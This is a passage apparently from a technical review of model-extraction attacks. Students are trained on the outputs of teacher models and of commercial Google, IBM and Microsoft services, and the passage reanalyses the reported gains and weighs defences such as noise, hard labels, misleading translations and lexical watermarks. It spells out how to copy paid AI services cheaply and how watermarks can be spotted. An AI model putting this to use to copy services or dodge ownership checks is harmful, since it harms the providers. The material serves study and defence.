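Combining teachers should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each label 80% of texts correctly, there are two possible labels, and the teachers' mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority vote is right on 89.6% of the texts. If the teachers are identical, they make the same mistakes and the vote is right on 80%. Real teachers fall between these cases. If they behaved as one model on half of the texts and independently on the rest, the vote would be right on 84.8%.

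When two teachers return different hard labels for a text, neither label has a majority. If one returns "positive" and the other "negative", the averaged loss is −½ log *q* − ½ log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability the student gives to "positive". This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.5, so training on the text pushes the student towards giving both labels equal probability.

The second teacher can still help indirectly. If both teachers are right on 80% of the texts and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the correct label for 64% of the texts, agree on the wrong label for 4% and disagree on 32%. Where they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Because the student uses the same weights for all texts, what it learns from these cleaner labels can also help it on the disputed ones. If it could only guess on the disputed texts, it would get half of them right and score 80% overall,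 no better than one teacher. Krishna and colleagues had used agreement similarly, training students only on the nonsense queries that five teachers answered alike.

The benefit of a second teacher is clearer on film reviews than on financial texts. In one set of runs with soft labels, Xu and colleagues trained students on each of two teachers separately and then on both.

| | SST | FST |
|---|---|---|
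| First teacher | 87.92% | 74.94% |
| Its student | 90.44% | 82.03% |
| Second teacher | 89.40% | 80.00% |
| Its student | 90.12% | 87.85% |
| Student of both | 91.82% | 88.86% |

The student trained with both teachers beat the better single-teacher student by 1.4 points on SST and by 1.0 point, or four texts, on the financial test, FST. In the comparison of pooling and averaging, what is apparently the same two-teacher student scored 90.53%. Its two reported scores therefore differ by more than the second teacher added.

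On the short film reviews in SST, the students of both teachers scored 91.57% and 91.82% in the two comparisons, slightly above the in-domain model's 91.49%. An attacker without any human labels for these reviews could therefore do about as well as someone who had them. On the financial texts, the students of two teachers scored about seven to nine points below the in-domain model.

### Four teachers with a quarter of the data each

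The two teachers in those runs differed in quality, so the effect of the number of teachers is hard to isolate. Xu and colleagues therefore divided the source training data into four separate parts and trained one teacher on each. They compared students that learned from these teachers, individually and together, with a student whose teacher was trained on all the data. The teachers and students were BERT models for sentiment and standard Transformers for translation.

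| Training data of the teacher or teachers | SST: teacher | SST: student | Law: teacher | Law: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter A | 85.39% | 87.37% | 20.75 | 22.60 |
| Quarter B | 84.51% | 86.22% | 21.01 | 21.67 |
| Quarter C | 86.44% | 87.70% | 20.79 | 21.76 |
| Quarter D | 86.60% | 87.31% | 20.68 | 21.80 |
| A and B, two teachers | – | 88.30% | – | 22.87 |
| A to D, four teachers | – | 89.18% | – | 22.97 |
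| All data, one teacher | 87.92% | 88.58% | 23.33 | 23.82 |

On short film reviews, the student of four weak teachers did slightly better than the student of the one strong teacher and 1.26 points better than the strong teacher itself. On legal texts, it did worse than both. The sentiment results support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that several weaker models can catch up with the full one, but the translation results don't.

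The sentiment result is uncertain. The 0.6-point lead over the other student is 11 texts out of 1,821. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two students gave nearly identical answers, with exactly one of them right on fewer than about 31 texts.

The student of the full-data teacher also scored 88.58% here, against 90.13% in the main comparison. The lower figure matches the one Xu and colleagues report for a student trained on hard labels, so the students in this experiment probably saw only the categories the teachers chose. That would limit the benefit of pooling, because a two-two split among four teachers leaves no majority. If the teachers make mistakes independently, adding a fourth hard-label teacher to a vote of three doesn't improve accuracy. With four teachers at 80% accuracy, at least three are right on 81.9% of texts, and they tie on 15.4%. Breaking the ties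 at random gives 89.6% accuracy, the same as with three teachers.

The four teachers' mistakes were far from independent. Their average accuracy was 85.7%, and if their mistakes had been independent, a vote among them would have been right about 94.5% of the time. The student of all four reached 89.18%. Using separate training data for each teacher removes mistakes that come from chance features of one quarter of the data, but not those that come from BERT's pretraining or from the difference between long and short reviews, which all four teachers share.

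Translation also gains less from pooling because two sound translations of one sentence may use different words, so several teachers give the student several versions to learn. Wallace and colleagues had suggested that students learn quickly from machine translations because a single teacher's wording is consistent, and pooling reduces that consistency. Dividing the data also leaves each teacher's share with fewer examples of a rare term, or none. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues combined two commercial translation services on legal texts, the student trained on the better service alone did best.

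The single-teacher results are more consistent. All ten students, five for each task, beat their teachers, generally by more when the teacher was weaker. Students of teachers trained on a quarter of the data led by 0.7 to 2.0 points on SST and 0.7 to 1.9 BLEU on legal texts, while students of teachers trained on all the data led by 0.66 points and 0.49 BLEU. The ten comparisons aren't independent, because the students in each task were scored on the same test set, but they do make it less likely that the small translation leads are due to chance alone.

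### Large language models share mistakes

For an attacker who combines today's language models, the assumption that their errors are independent is doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

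Voting helps less when models tend to give the same wrong answer, even if one model's being wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. With three such models that are each right 80% of the time, exactly two are wrong on 9.6% of questions. If those two chose randomly among three wrong options, they would agree and outvote the correct model on 3.2% of all questions. If they agreed at the measured rate of 60%, they would outvote it on 5.8%.

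An attacker can't avoid overlapping mistakes just by using teachers from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. But the most accurate models, which an attacker would most like to combine, made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 15 models had been independent and each right only 70% of the time, their majority would have been correct on 95% of questions. An attacker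 who pooled the answers of such models with equal weight could easily end up with a worse training set than the best model alone would give.

### Choosing among teachers

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to choose between teachers when a student learns from several language models. None of the experiments below is an attack on a commercial service, and most use information that an attacker would not have.

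*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) trained students on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions and on teachers' written explanations. With an existing method for combining explanations, adding more teachers eventually made the students worse. The study then used four teachers with 2.85 to 8 billion weights each and students of three sizes, the largest with 783 million. The scores below are averages over four question sets on common sense, science and medicine.

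| Training of the student | 77 million weights | 248 million | 783 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.5% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct answers and all four teachers' explanations | 42.4% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct answers and one teacher's explanation, chosen for each question | 45.7% | 56.6% | 67.2% |

At every size, using explanations from all four teachers together gave slightly worse results than using none. Adding a small model, trained on questions with known answers to choose one teacher for each question, turned the loss into a gain of 2 to 4 points.

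The largest student in the last row beat every teacher on two of the four sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 76.6%, against 69.2% for the best teacher. But the student that learned from correct answers alone scored 72.0%, so it beat all four teachers without learning from them. An attacker with only the teachers' answers might not get that part of the lead.

*Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) checks the teachers more directly, letting a teacher guide the student on a question only if the teacher's own answer passes a verifier. A common method instead assigns each question to the teacher that specialises in its subject, but a specialist is sometimes wrong where another teacher is right. An attacker could build a verifier for programming, where tests show whether a program works, but checking the tone of a financial sentence would require paying someone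 to label it.

Adding weaker teachers can improve a student. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) trained a student to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The student did better with four teachers than with only the strongest. It had to retain enough information to reconstruct each teacher's embedding, so it could learn different information about the same text from each teacher without having to decide which one was right.

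A student can also combine teachers with different strengths. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), one student with 1.5 billion weights learned from several teachers of the same size and beat the best of them on five of nine tests of mathematics, programming and logic. As in the experiments with BERT, the student did not need a larger network to win. But the method also trains the student to match the teachers' internal representations, which a black-box API does not return.

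*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) includes a condition closer to an imitation attack, in which the student trains on texts that the teachers wrote. With specialist teachers of its own size, 1.7 billion weights, the student recovered about 95% to 98% of their skill in their specialties across the four training methods tested. When the teachers had 8 billion weights, plain training on their texts recovered 99.3% of their skill on a group of tasks in which models act as agents. However, that student's scores outside the teachers' specialties fell by 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 points when the teachers were small. A test confined to the target domain would not reveal this loss.

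## The same attack on Google, IBM and Microsoft services

Xu and colleagues also attacked commercial services whose design and training data they did not know. They queried Google Cloud and IBM Cloud for sentiment labels, and Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing Translator for German-to-English translations. They used the same target domains and test sets as in the experiments with their own teacher models.

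| Texts | Service | Queries | Price | Teacher | Student | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | Google | 9,613 | $5 | 84.62% | 88.26% | +3.64 |
| | IBM | 9,613 | free | 87.26% | 89.17% | +1.91 |
| | Both | 9,613 each | $5 | – | 89.75% | – |
| Financial texts (FST) | Google | 1,968 | free | 68.35% | 83.85% | +15.50 |
| | IBM | 1,968 | free | 58.73% | 85.01% | +26.28 |
| | Both | 1,968 each | free | – | 89.82% | – |
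| Legal texts (BLEU) | Google | 2 million | $6,822 | 30.43 | 31.99 | +1.56 |
| | Bing | 2 million | $3,396 | 34.22 | 35.45 | +1.23 |
| | Both | 2 million each | $10,218 | – | 34.94 | – |
| Koran (BLEU) | Google | 579,000 | $1,211 | 14.31 | 14.63 | +0.32 |
| | Bing | 579,000 | $590 | 13.24 | 13.71 | +0.47 |
| | Both | 579,000 each | $1,801 | – | 15.25 | – |

Each of the eight students that learned from only one service scored higher than that service. The sentiment query counts equal the size of each whole dataset, including the test texts. Xu and colleagues needed the services' answers to the test texts to grade the services, but an attacker would not have to buy those answers. The training portions contained 6,920 film reviews and 1,413 financial sentences.

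### Which leads exceed sampling error

Xu and colleagues describe all the leads as significant. They support this with standard deviations over five training runs, which don't account for chance variation in the choice of test texts. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* texts, the standard error from this variation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Google's service this is 2.3 points on the 396 financial texts and 0.8 points on the 1,821 film reviews, so the 95% ranges are about ±4.6 and ±1.7 points.

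McNemar's test is a better check because the student and the service were tested on the same texts. Xu and colleagues do not report how many texts only one of them got right, but the reported scores set a maximum for that number, and the maximum gives the lowest possible test statistic. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Lead in texts | Lowest possible test value |
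|---|---|---|
| FST: student over IBM | 104 | 49 |
| FST: student over Google | 61 | 20 |
| SST: student over Google | 66 | 8.9 |
| SST: student over IBM | 35 | 2.8 |
| FST: student of both over IBM's student | 19 | 3.6 |
| SST: student of both over IBM's student | 11 | 0.3 |

The top three leads are statistically significant no matter how the models' errors overlap. The lead over IBM on film reviews is significant if there were fewer than 315 texts, or 17% of the test, that only one of the two models got right. That is likely, since the figure was 13.5% in Stanton and colleagues' film-review experiment. Adding a second service almost certainly helped on the financial texts. The improvement on film reviews may well be due to chance, because it is significant only if there were fewer than 29 texts that just one of the two students got right.

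For translation, Card and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the differences between pairs of English–German systems. The average of their fitted values gives a standard error of about 0.54 BLEU for a test of 1,000 sentences, so a lead must exceed about 1.06 to be significant. Both single-service leads on legal texts exceed this threshold, but neither lead on the Koran does. The student trained on both services beat the better service by 0.94, which is just below the threshold. The threshold is approximate because Card and colleagues worked with news, and religious or legal prose may vary more or less. They also warn that when a test is small for the effect it measures, significant differences tend to exaggerate the true ones, a caution that applies to the legal leads because they are not far above the threshold.

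### Services that scored below a constant answer

The student's 26.3-point lead over IBM's service is partly due to the service's poor accuracy. A program that always answered "positive" would probably be right on about 69% of the financial texts, or 274 of the 396, while Google's service got 271 right and IBM's got 233. IBM's shortfall against that program accounts for about 10.6 points of the student's lead. The students did learn something, because they got 58 and 62 more texts right than the program would.

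The services can probably tell good news from bad, but were measuring a different kind of sentiment from the one on the test. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* defines sentiment as the emotional leaning of a text and the attitude of its writer. The annotators for *Good Debt or Bad Debt* had to judge whether a sentence might raise or lower the company's stock price, and to treat any other kind of sentiment as neutral. "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter" is bad news for an investor, but its writer expresses no emotion. A service using Google's definition would be correct to score it near zero, but would get no credit on the test.

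### From scores to two categories

The test allowed only two answers, but the services can give more. Google's returns a score from −1 to 1, and its guide gives 0.1 as an example of a neutral score. The guide advises customers to choose their own threshold for "clearly positive" and adjust it after checking the results, for example from 0.25 down to 0.15. IBM describes its service as sorting text into positive, negative or neutral, and a related IBM library returns a separate probability for each of the three. Xu and colleagues had to turn these outputs into two categories to grade the services, and into pairs of soft labels to train the students, but they do not describe either conversion.

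A badly placed threshold could give the student a large lead over the service, but only if the student trains on the service's scores rather than on its thresholded labels. Suppose a service gives every piece of good news a score of 0.1 and every piece of bad news −0.3. With a threshold of 0 it gets everything right, but with a threshold of 0.25 it calls everything negative and gets about 31% right. Now suppose the researchers rescale each score *s* to (*s* + 1)/2 to make a soft label. Good news gets 0.55 for "positive" and bad news gets 0.35. A student that copies these numbers and picks the likelier category is right every time, so it beats the service at the 0.25 threshold by about 69 points without having learned anything that was not already in the scores.

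A bad threshold explains part of the gap only if Xu and colleagues used different cut-offs for the service and the student, and it is not possible to tell from their description whether they did. If the cut-off was the same for both, the student would learn the service's error. For example, if the service scored good news at −0.1, the soft label would be 0.45, and a faithful student would call the news negative too.

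Neutral answers are a more likely cause, because they require no such mismatch. Suppose IBM's service called 35% of the financial texts neutral and was right on 90% of the rest. If each neutral answer counted as a mistake, its accuracy would be 58.5%, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues measured. The student has no neutral category, so it must choose positive or negative. If it labelled all the neutral texts positive and matched the service on the rest, it would gain about 24 points and reach 83%. These inputs are invented, but they show that an ordinary rate of neutral answers could produce nearly the whole lead.

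*Good Debt or Bad Debt* contains a precedent in one of the simple programs it tested, which counted positive and negative words from a list made for financial texts and answered "neutral" if it found none. The program recognised only 19% of the positive sentences and 22% of the negative ones because it called most sentences neutral. Graded on those two groups alone, it would score about 20%, far below a coin toss, even though it seldom confused good news with bad. People also find it difficult to tell positive sentences from neutral ones. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 75.2% of sentences when choosing between those two labels, since companies often describe routine events in glowing terms, but they almost always agreed when choosing between positive and negative.

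The student could also make a real gain on sentences the service left neutral, because what it learns from texts with more definite answers can help it there. A customer who needs a positive or negative verdict does get a more useful product. But a fair comparison would give the service a sensible rule for neutral texts and a threshold tuned on a few dozen labelled examples, as Google's guide recommends. Xu and colleagues set aside 159 labelled financial sentences for development, enough for a rough adjustment.

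The researchers' own teacher models had only two outputs, so neutral answers could not arise, but the students of those models still led by about 8.7 points on the financial texts. This gives some idea of how much of the lead over the commercial services is not due to scoring. The leads over Google and IBM were about 7 and 18 points larger. Unknown training data, neutral answers or the cut-off could account for the excess.

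Students trained on the answers of Google, IBM and the local BERT teacher reached 83.9%, 85.0% and 83.6%, although the teachers had scored 68.4%, 58.7% and 74.9%. If a teacher's accuracy reflected how much useful information its answers contained, IBM's student should have come last, but it came first, by a margin too small to matter. The simplest explanation is that IBM's scores were about as informative as the others and that converting them to two categories discarded much of that information. This is an inference, since a weak teacher whose mistakes were scattered at random could also have produced a good student.

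On film reviews, which are full of emotion, the services scored 85% and 87%, close to the local BERT teacher's 88%, and their students beat them by ordinary margins. This fits the explanation from neutral answers, but it fits equally well with the one Xu and colleagues prefer, that students gain most where the target domain is far from the teacher's. Counting the services' neutral answers, or their mistakes on good and bad news separately, would help decide between the two. The original answers may no longer exist, because Xu and colleagues wrote that they would delete the retrieved results to limit misuse.

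### A translation student with knowledge of its own

Xu and colleagues built the translation students used to attack Google and Bing on mBART, a public network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. They chose it because in preliminary experiments it worked better against commercial services than an ordinary Transformer, which they had used for the local translation students. mBART's knowledge of German and English came from neither Google nor Bing, and it may have helped the student produce fluent sentences where the service's were clumsy.

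This makes it hard to tell what produced the student's leads on legal text. The copy of Bing that Wallace and colleagues made in 2020 scored half a point below the service on news, while the later copy scored 1.2 points above it on law. The kind of text, the direction of translation and the student's starting point all changed between the two experiments. Xu and colleagues do not report how the ordinary Transformer scored against the commercial services, which would have shown how much of the lead came from pretraining. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use mBART for free. But the legal result is evidence of what imitation can do when combined with a good public model, and only weak evidence of what it can do alone.

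It is also unclear whether law was a new domain for the services. On the legal test, Google scored about 6 points and Bing about 10 points above the better of the local teachers, which had trained on a general collection. The services may have been stronger translators overall, but they may also have trained on legal documents, including some from the same public collection. If so, the legal students beat their teachers in a domain the teachers already knew, where students have less room to improve on them than in an unfamiliar one.

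### Why a second translator lowered the score

On legal texts, the student trained on Bing alone scored 35.45, and the student trained on both services scored 34.94. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in quality between the services, since Bing was almost 4 points ahead of Google. Pooling gave both services' translations the same weight. If Bing used the standard English term for a legal concept and Google used a looser one, the student learned to split its probability between them, which made it less likely to use the standard term than if it had learned from Bing alone.

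A difference in quality between the services cannot be the whole reason. On the financial texts, Google's measured accuracy was almost 10 points above IBM's, yet the student trained on both still scored nearly 5 points higher than the better of the two single-service students. The form of the answers may explain the contrast. When a text's sentiment is uncertain, a sentiment service returns a score near the middle, which has little influence on the student. A translation service returns only words, so a doubtful translation influences the student as much as a certain one. On the Koran, where the services were only about one point apart, pooling raised the score by 0.6 over Google's student.

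The drop on law was 0.5 BLEU, which is several times the spread between training runs but too small for a test of 1,000 sentences to detect reliably, so the order might change with different legal sentences. Either way, the second service doubled the number of queries and tripled the attacker's bill without any measurable benefit. For sentiment, the attacker could also average the two services' scores instead of pooling their answers. The results were practically the same on film reviews. On financial texts, averaging gave 88.86% and pooling 89.82%, a difference within the spread between runs.

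### Queries against human labels

Xu and colleagues also estimated what the same labels would have cost from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks.

| Texts | Human labels | Queries to both services | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | $480.65 | $5 | 96 |
| Financial texts | $98.40 | free | – |
| Legal texts | $1.6 million | $10,218 | 157 |
| Koran | $463,000 | $1,801 | 257 |

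They write that human annotation could cost 20 to 150 times as much as querying, which doesn't match their own figures. The factor of 20 would fit the financial texts if those queries had cost $5, but they list them as free. The factor of 150 is close to the ratio for law and well below the ratio for the Koran. An attacker who bought legal translations from Bing alone, the cheaper and better choice, would have paid $3,396. Human translation would have cost about 471 times as much.

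Xu and colleagues make a second slip when they give the price of a label as 0.05 cents. At that rate, labeling the 9,613 film reviews would have cost $4.81, slightly less than Google charged. The total of $480.65 implies a price of 0.05 dollars, or five cents. Five cents also matches the hourly wage of about $30 that they mention, if a worker labels ten texts a minute. Their price of 80 cents per translation matches the stated $32 an hour if one translation takes a minute and a half.

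For sentiment, using the services instead of human labelers saves little money, even though the ratio between the two costs is large. Human labels for all the financial texts would cost less than $100 at five cents each, and a model trained on human labels scored 97.7%, almost 8 points more than the best student trained on the services' labels. Few companies that sell financial analysis would accept that loss of accuracy to save $98.40. The estimate is low because it covers one untrained worker per sentence, whereas the real labels came from five to eight people with a background in finance. Paying that many people at the same rate would cost between $490 and $790, and specialists would charge more.

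The saving matters far more in translation, where the attack costs a few thousand dollars and human translations cost hundreds of thousands or more. Human translations also produce a better model here. The in-domain model for law scored 38.5, about 3 points above Bing's student, even without mBART's pretraining. But for an attacker who lacks a million dollars, the student is the best product available. Computing costs would not change this much, since Xu and colleagues report that every experiment could run on a single graphics card.

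*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded what companies charged for 10,000 sentiment queries. In 2022, Google charged $2.50, Amazon $0.75 and the Chinese company Baidu $3.70. Google's and Amazon's prices had not changed since 2020. At these rates, labels for the film reviews would have cost $2.40 from Google and $0.72 from Amazon, so the bill of $5 was not unusually low.

### A teacher that no longer exists

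Xu and colleagues presented their results at a conference in October 2022. Anyone who sends the same texts to the same companies today will query different models, and providers often change a model without telling customers how the change will affect results on their data.

*HAPI* gives an idea of how quickly commercial services change. Chen and Jin's team sent the same texts, images and recordings to such services more than once between 2020 and 2022 and compared the answers. The sentiment datasets included long film reviews and Yelp reviews but no financial texts, and the services included Google's but not IBM's. Across all tasks, performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs, sometimes for the worse.

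Between tests, Amazon's sentiment service changed its verdict on about 10% of the film reviews, while its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. With two possible verdicts, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the updates must have corrected about 5.5% of the verdicts and made about 4.5% wrong, or the reverse. Students trained before and after such an update would learn from different mistakes. The service's confidence scores also changed, even where the verdict stayed the same, rising on English reviews and falling on Chinese ones. For a student that trains on soft labels, this alone changes the training data.

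Google has since replaced the version it sold in 2022. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* list an August 2023 preview of a second version with "major updates" to sentiment analysis. If the new version classifies financial news more accurately, or scores fewer sentences near zero, the 15-point lead could shrink even if the attack stayed the same. A new experiment could still test the general claim, but it would need to publish the rule that turns scores into categories, count the neutral answers, and grade the service with both the raw threshold and a tuned one. For translation, it would also need a second student without mBART's pretraining.

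## Defences that alter the teacher's answers

A company that sells a model's answers cannot easily tell an attacker's queries from a customer's, so any change it makes to spoil copying also affects the answers its customers get. The simplest change is to add random noise to the teacher's scores. Such noise produced the clearest cases of students beating their teachers, because it reduced the teachers' performance far more than the students'.

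He and colleagues tried it on their four BERT teachers. The attacker sent each teacher as many texts as it had been trained on, using reviews or news articles from outside the teacher's data.

| Test | Queries | Teacher, no noise | Student, no noise | Teacher, strong noise | Student, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
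| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Blog | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 62.2% | 81.8% |

Without noise, all four students scored below their teachers. With strong noise (0.50), the teachers lost 7.8 to 34.9 points and the students only 1.5 to 6.4, so all four students scored above their teachers, by 4.7 to 19.6 points. With milder noise (0.20 on the same scale), the teachers lost at most 1.7 points and the students at most 2.9, which is too little to stop an attacker. The result surprised He and colleagues, who could only conjecture that the noisy scores still contain useful information. Xu and colleagues, who later saw the same effect, attributed it to noise reduction during training.

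### How noise averages out

A student uses the same weights for every text, so it tends to give similar texts similar scores. Suppose *N* texts are so alike that the student must give them all the same score *q*, while the teacher scores each one separately. The student's loss is then lowest when *q* is the average of the teacher's scores, just as it is when several teachers score the same text. If each returned score is the teacher's real score *t* plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average is *t* plus an error with standard deviation σ/√*N*. With 25 texts, this standard deviation is a fifth of that for a single answer.

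For example, suppose the teacher scores a text 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", and the company adds separate noise with σ = 0.5 to each score. The gap between the scores is 0.8, and the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The wrong category therefore gets the higher score in about 13% of answers. When the scores are averaged over 25 such texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.14, and the wrong category gets the higher score less than once in a million times. A customer who asks about one text sees one noisy answer, while the student learns from all 25. Milder noise did so little damage to the teachers because it rarely changes a single answer. With σ = 0.2, only about 0.2% of them change.

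Averaging also works on hard labels. Suppose a teacher classifies every text correctly but flips 30% of its labels at random before returning them, so the returned labels are 70% accurate. Among many similar positive texts, about 70% carry the label "positive". The student fits these labels best by giving "positive" a probability of 0.7, so it always answers "positive", which is correct. With only five similar texts, the majority label is right 84% of the time, and with 25 it is right 98% of the time.

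Now suppose that a second teacher labels every review correctly except those containing a phrase like "not bad", which it always labels negative. These reviews are all positive and make up 30% of the texts, so its accuracy is also 70%. Because they all carry the same wrong label, averaging over similar texts doesn't remove the error. The student copies the mistake and scores 70%, however many queries the attacker buys.

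The students' losses in the table fit this account. The Blog student had the fewest queries and lost 6.4 points, the TP-US student lost 2.6, and the two students with more than 100,000 queries lost about 1.5 each. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Averaging can also fail if a student memorises each noisy answer separately, which is easier when it has few texts and trains on them many times.

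Averaging brings the student closer to the teacher's original answer rather than to the correct one. This explains how a student can beat the noisy teacher but not how it could beat the clean teacher, and none of the four students in the table did.

### Hard labels and noise on a new domain

The students that Xu and colleagues trained on short film reviews (SST) and financial texts (FST) outperformed their teachers before any defence was applied, because they had trained on the target domain. The table shows how altering the answers affected the first teacher and its student.

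| Answers returned | SST: teacher | SST: student | FST: teacher | FST: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 87.92% | 90.44% | 74.94% | 82.03% |
| Hard labels | 87.92% | 88.58% | 74.94% | 80.25% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 87.94% | 90.23% | 75.24% | 83.65% |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 86.79% | 90.07% | 69.27% | 83.75% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 78.06% | 87.98% | 58.33% | 76.41% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5, verdict kept | 87.92% | 89.35% | 74.94% | 81.72% |

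The strongest noise lowered the teacher's score on film reviews by 9.9 points and the student's by 2.5. On financial texts, the teacher lost 16.6 points and the student 5.6, but the student trained on the noisy answers still scored 1.5 points higher than the teacher without noise, a difference of six texts. If that difference is real, it comes from the student's training on financial texts, since the noise cannot have produced it. Xu and colleagues concluded that the noise generally harmed the service more than the attacker.

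Returning only hard labels doesn't change the service's accuracy. On film reviews, it lowered the first student's score by 1.9 points, but the student still scored slightly higher than its teacher. A student of the second teacher, which was built on RoBERTa, scored 90.12% with either kind of label. On financial texts, hard labels lowered the two students' scores by 1.8 and 2.3 points, but both still beat their teachers by more than five points. Xu and colleagues recommend hard labels as a modest defence. But customers then lose the confidence scores, which they may need to decide which texts a person should check.

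Flattening the scores, so that 0.95 becomes closer to 0.5, worked no better. When He and colleagues tried it, two student models improved by 0.4 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.5. Flattening keeps the scores in the same order, so a student can still learn which category the teacher scores highest, and roughly by how much.

The last row of the table shows noise that never changes the chosen category, so it doesn't affect customers who need only that. The service discards any draw of noise that would change the category and draws again. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on students as between that of the original scores and that of hard labels. That holds for the first teacher, but at σ = 0.5 the second teacher's students did worse than with hard labels, at 89.23% against 90.12% on film reviews and 84.41% against 85.57% on financial texts.

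Discarding draws leaves noise that no longer averages to zero. If the teacher scores a text 0.55 for "positive" and σ is 0.5, the remaining scores average about 0.80. For a text that the teacher scores 0.95, they average about 1.02, since noise can push a score above 1. The student can then barely distinguish a near tie from a confident prediction, and the scores it receives are still noisy.

### Why a looser bound proves nothing

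Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect noise to work. Their upper bound on the student's error in the target domain includes the teacher's error in the source domain. If noise changes the teacher's answers by Δ on average, the teacher's error rises by at most Δ, and the upper bound on the student's error rises with it. They write that this "could potentially" help the defence.

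Raising the upper bound on the student's error doesn't necessarily raise the error itself. The two teachers with 70% accuracy each differ from a perfect teacher on 30% of texts, so Δ is 0.3 for both and the bound rises by the same amount. Yet with enough similar texts, the first teacher's student makes no errors, while the second's is wrong on 30%. Proving that a defence works would require a lower bound on the student's error, and that bound would have to depend on whether the changes are random or consistent.

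### Translations chosen to mislead

A distortion that always pushes the student in the same direction does not average out. Wallace and colleagues used this idea to defend a translation model. The service replaces its usual translation with another good one that would steer a student's training off course.

For each sentence, the service produces its normal translation and 100 alternatives. It discards any alternative that differs too much from the normal translation, as measured by BLEU. For each one left, it computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that translation would move a student's weights. The service returns the alternative whose gradient points furthest from that of the normal translation. Because it has no access to the attacker's student, it computes these gradients on ten saved versions of a translation model of its own. If no alternative is similar enough,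 or none would mislead the student much, the service returns the normal translation.

Some of the changes look harmless. The teacher would normally translate one German sentence as "other places in the country had similar rooms", and one alternative translation only replaced "places" with "sites".

At one setting of the defence, the teacher's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU and the student's from 34.5 to 32.7. The company would give up 0.8 points of quality to increase its lead from 0.1 to 1.1 points. This is better than selling a worse model, which would have lowered both scores equally. Wallace and colleagues call the advantage small and the student's loss "not catastrophic".

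The defence reduced imitation much more than it reduced quality. BLEU between the student's and the teacher's translations fell from 69.7 to between 63.9 and 53.5, depending on how different an alternative translation the service accepted. Two models trained on the same human translations from different random starting points reach 62.1, so when the service accepted more distant alternatives, the student, though still able to translate, resembled its teacher less than an independently trained model would.

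Generating 100 candidates and computing their gradients also slows the service and raises its computing bill for every sentence, including those from ordinary customers. The test was favourable to the defence, since the student had the same design as the models the service used to predict its training. Wallace and colleagues did not test the defence on a student of a different design.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

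A watermark is meant to prove copying rather than prevent it. The API's owner hides a pattern in its answers and later looks for that pattern in a competitor's product. Because the pattern is in the wording, the owner can detect copying just as well when the student outperforms its teacher.

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, hid a watermark in the choice between interchangeable words. The company draws up a secret list of words that have synonyms or different American and British spellings. A secret function selects one version of each word, which the service then always uses. It might write "colour" but also "center", for instance. A student trained on the answers learns the same mixture of word choices and spellings.

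To test a suspect model, the company collects its outputs and counts how often the listed words appear in their secret version. If each word has *M* alternatives, an innocent model should use the secret version with probability 1/(*M* + 1), which is one half for a word with two spellings. If 15 of 20 listed words match, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, meaning an innocent model would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time. If all 20 match, the p-value is about one in 500,000. In a translation experiment, every listed word matched under the spelling rule and 87% matched under the synonym rule. The marks lowered translation quality by 0.5 and 0.1 BLEU, respectively.

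This calculation treats each occurrence as a separate coin toss, but repeated uses of the same word aren't independent. A model that writes American English will use "color" every time, even if it wasn't trained on the teacher's answers. If that one word made up all 20 occurrences and the secret version happened to be "color", the p-value would be one in 500,000, although such a model had a 50% chance of matching. A careful test would need many different words.

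The pattern is also easy to notice. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that comparing how often the 100 most common words occur in marked and ordinary text reveals the marked words. The paper's replacement method chooses between synonyms based on grammar. The service might write "area" after a pronoun and "region" after a word like "the", while keeping each word's overall frequency close to normal. With 36 grammatical tags and a rule based on the tags of three neighbouring words, there are 36³, or 46,656, possible conditions, and an attacker cannot tell which few the service uses.

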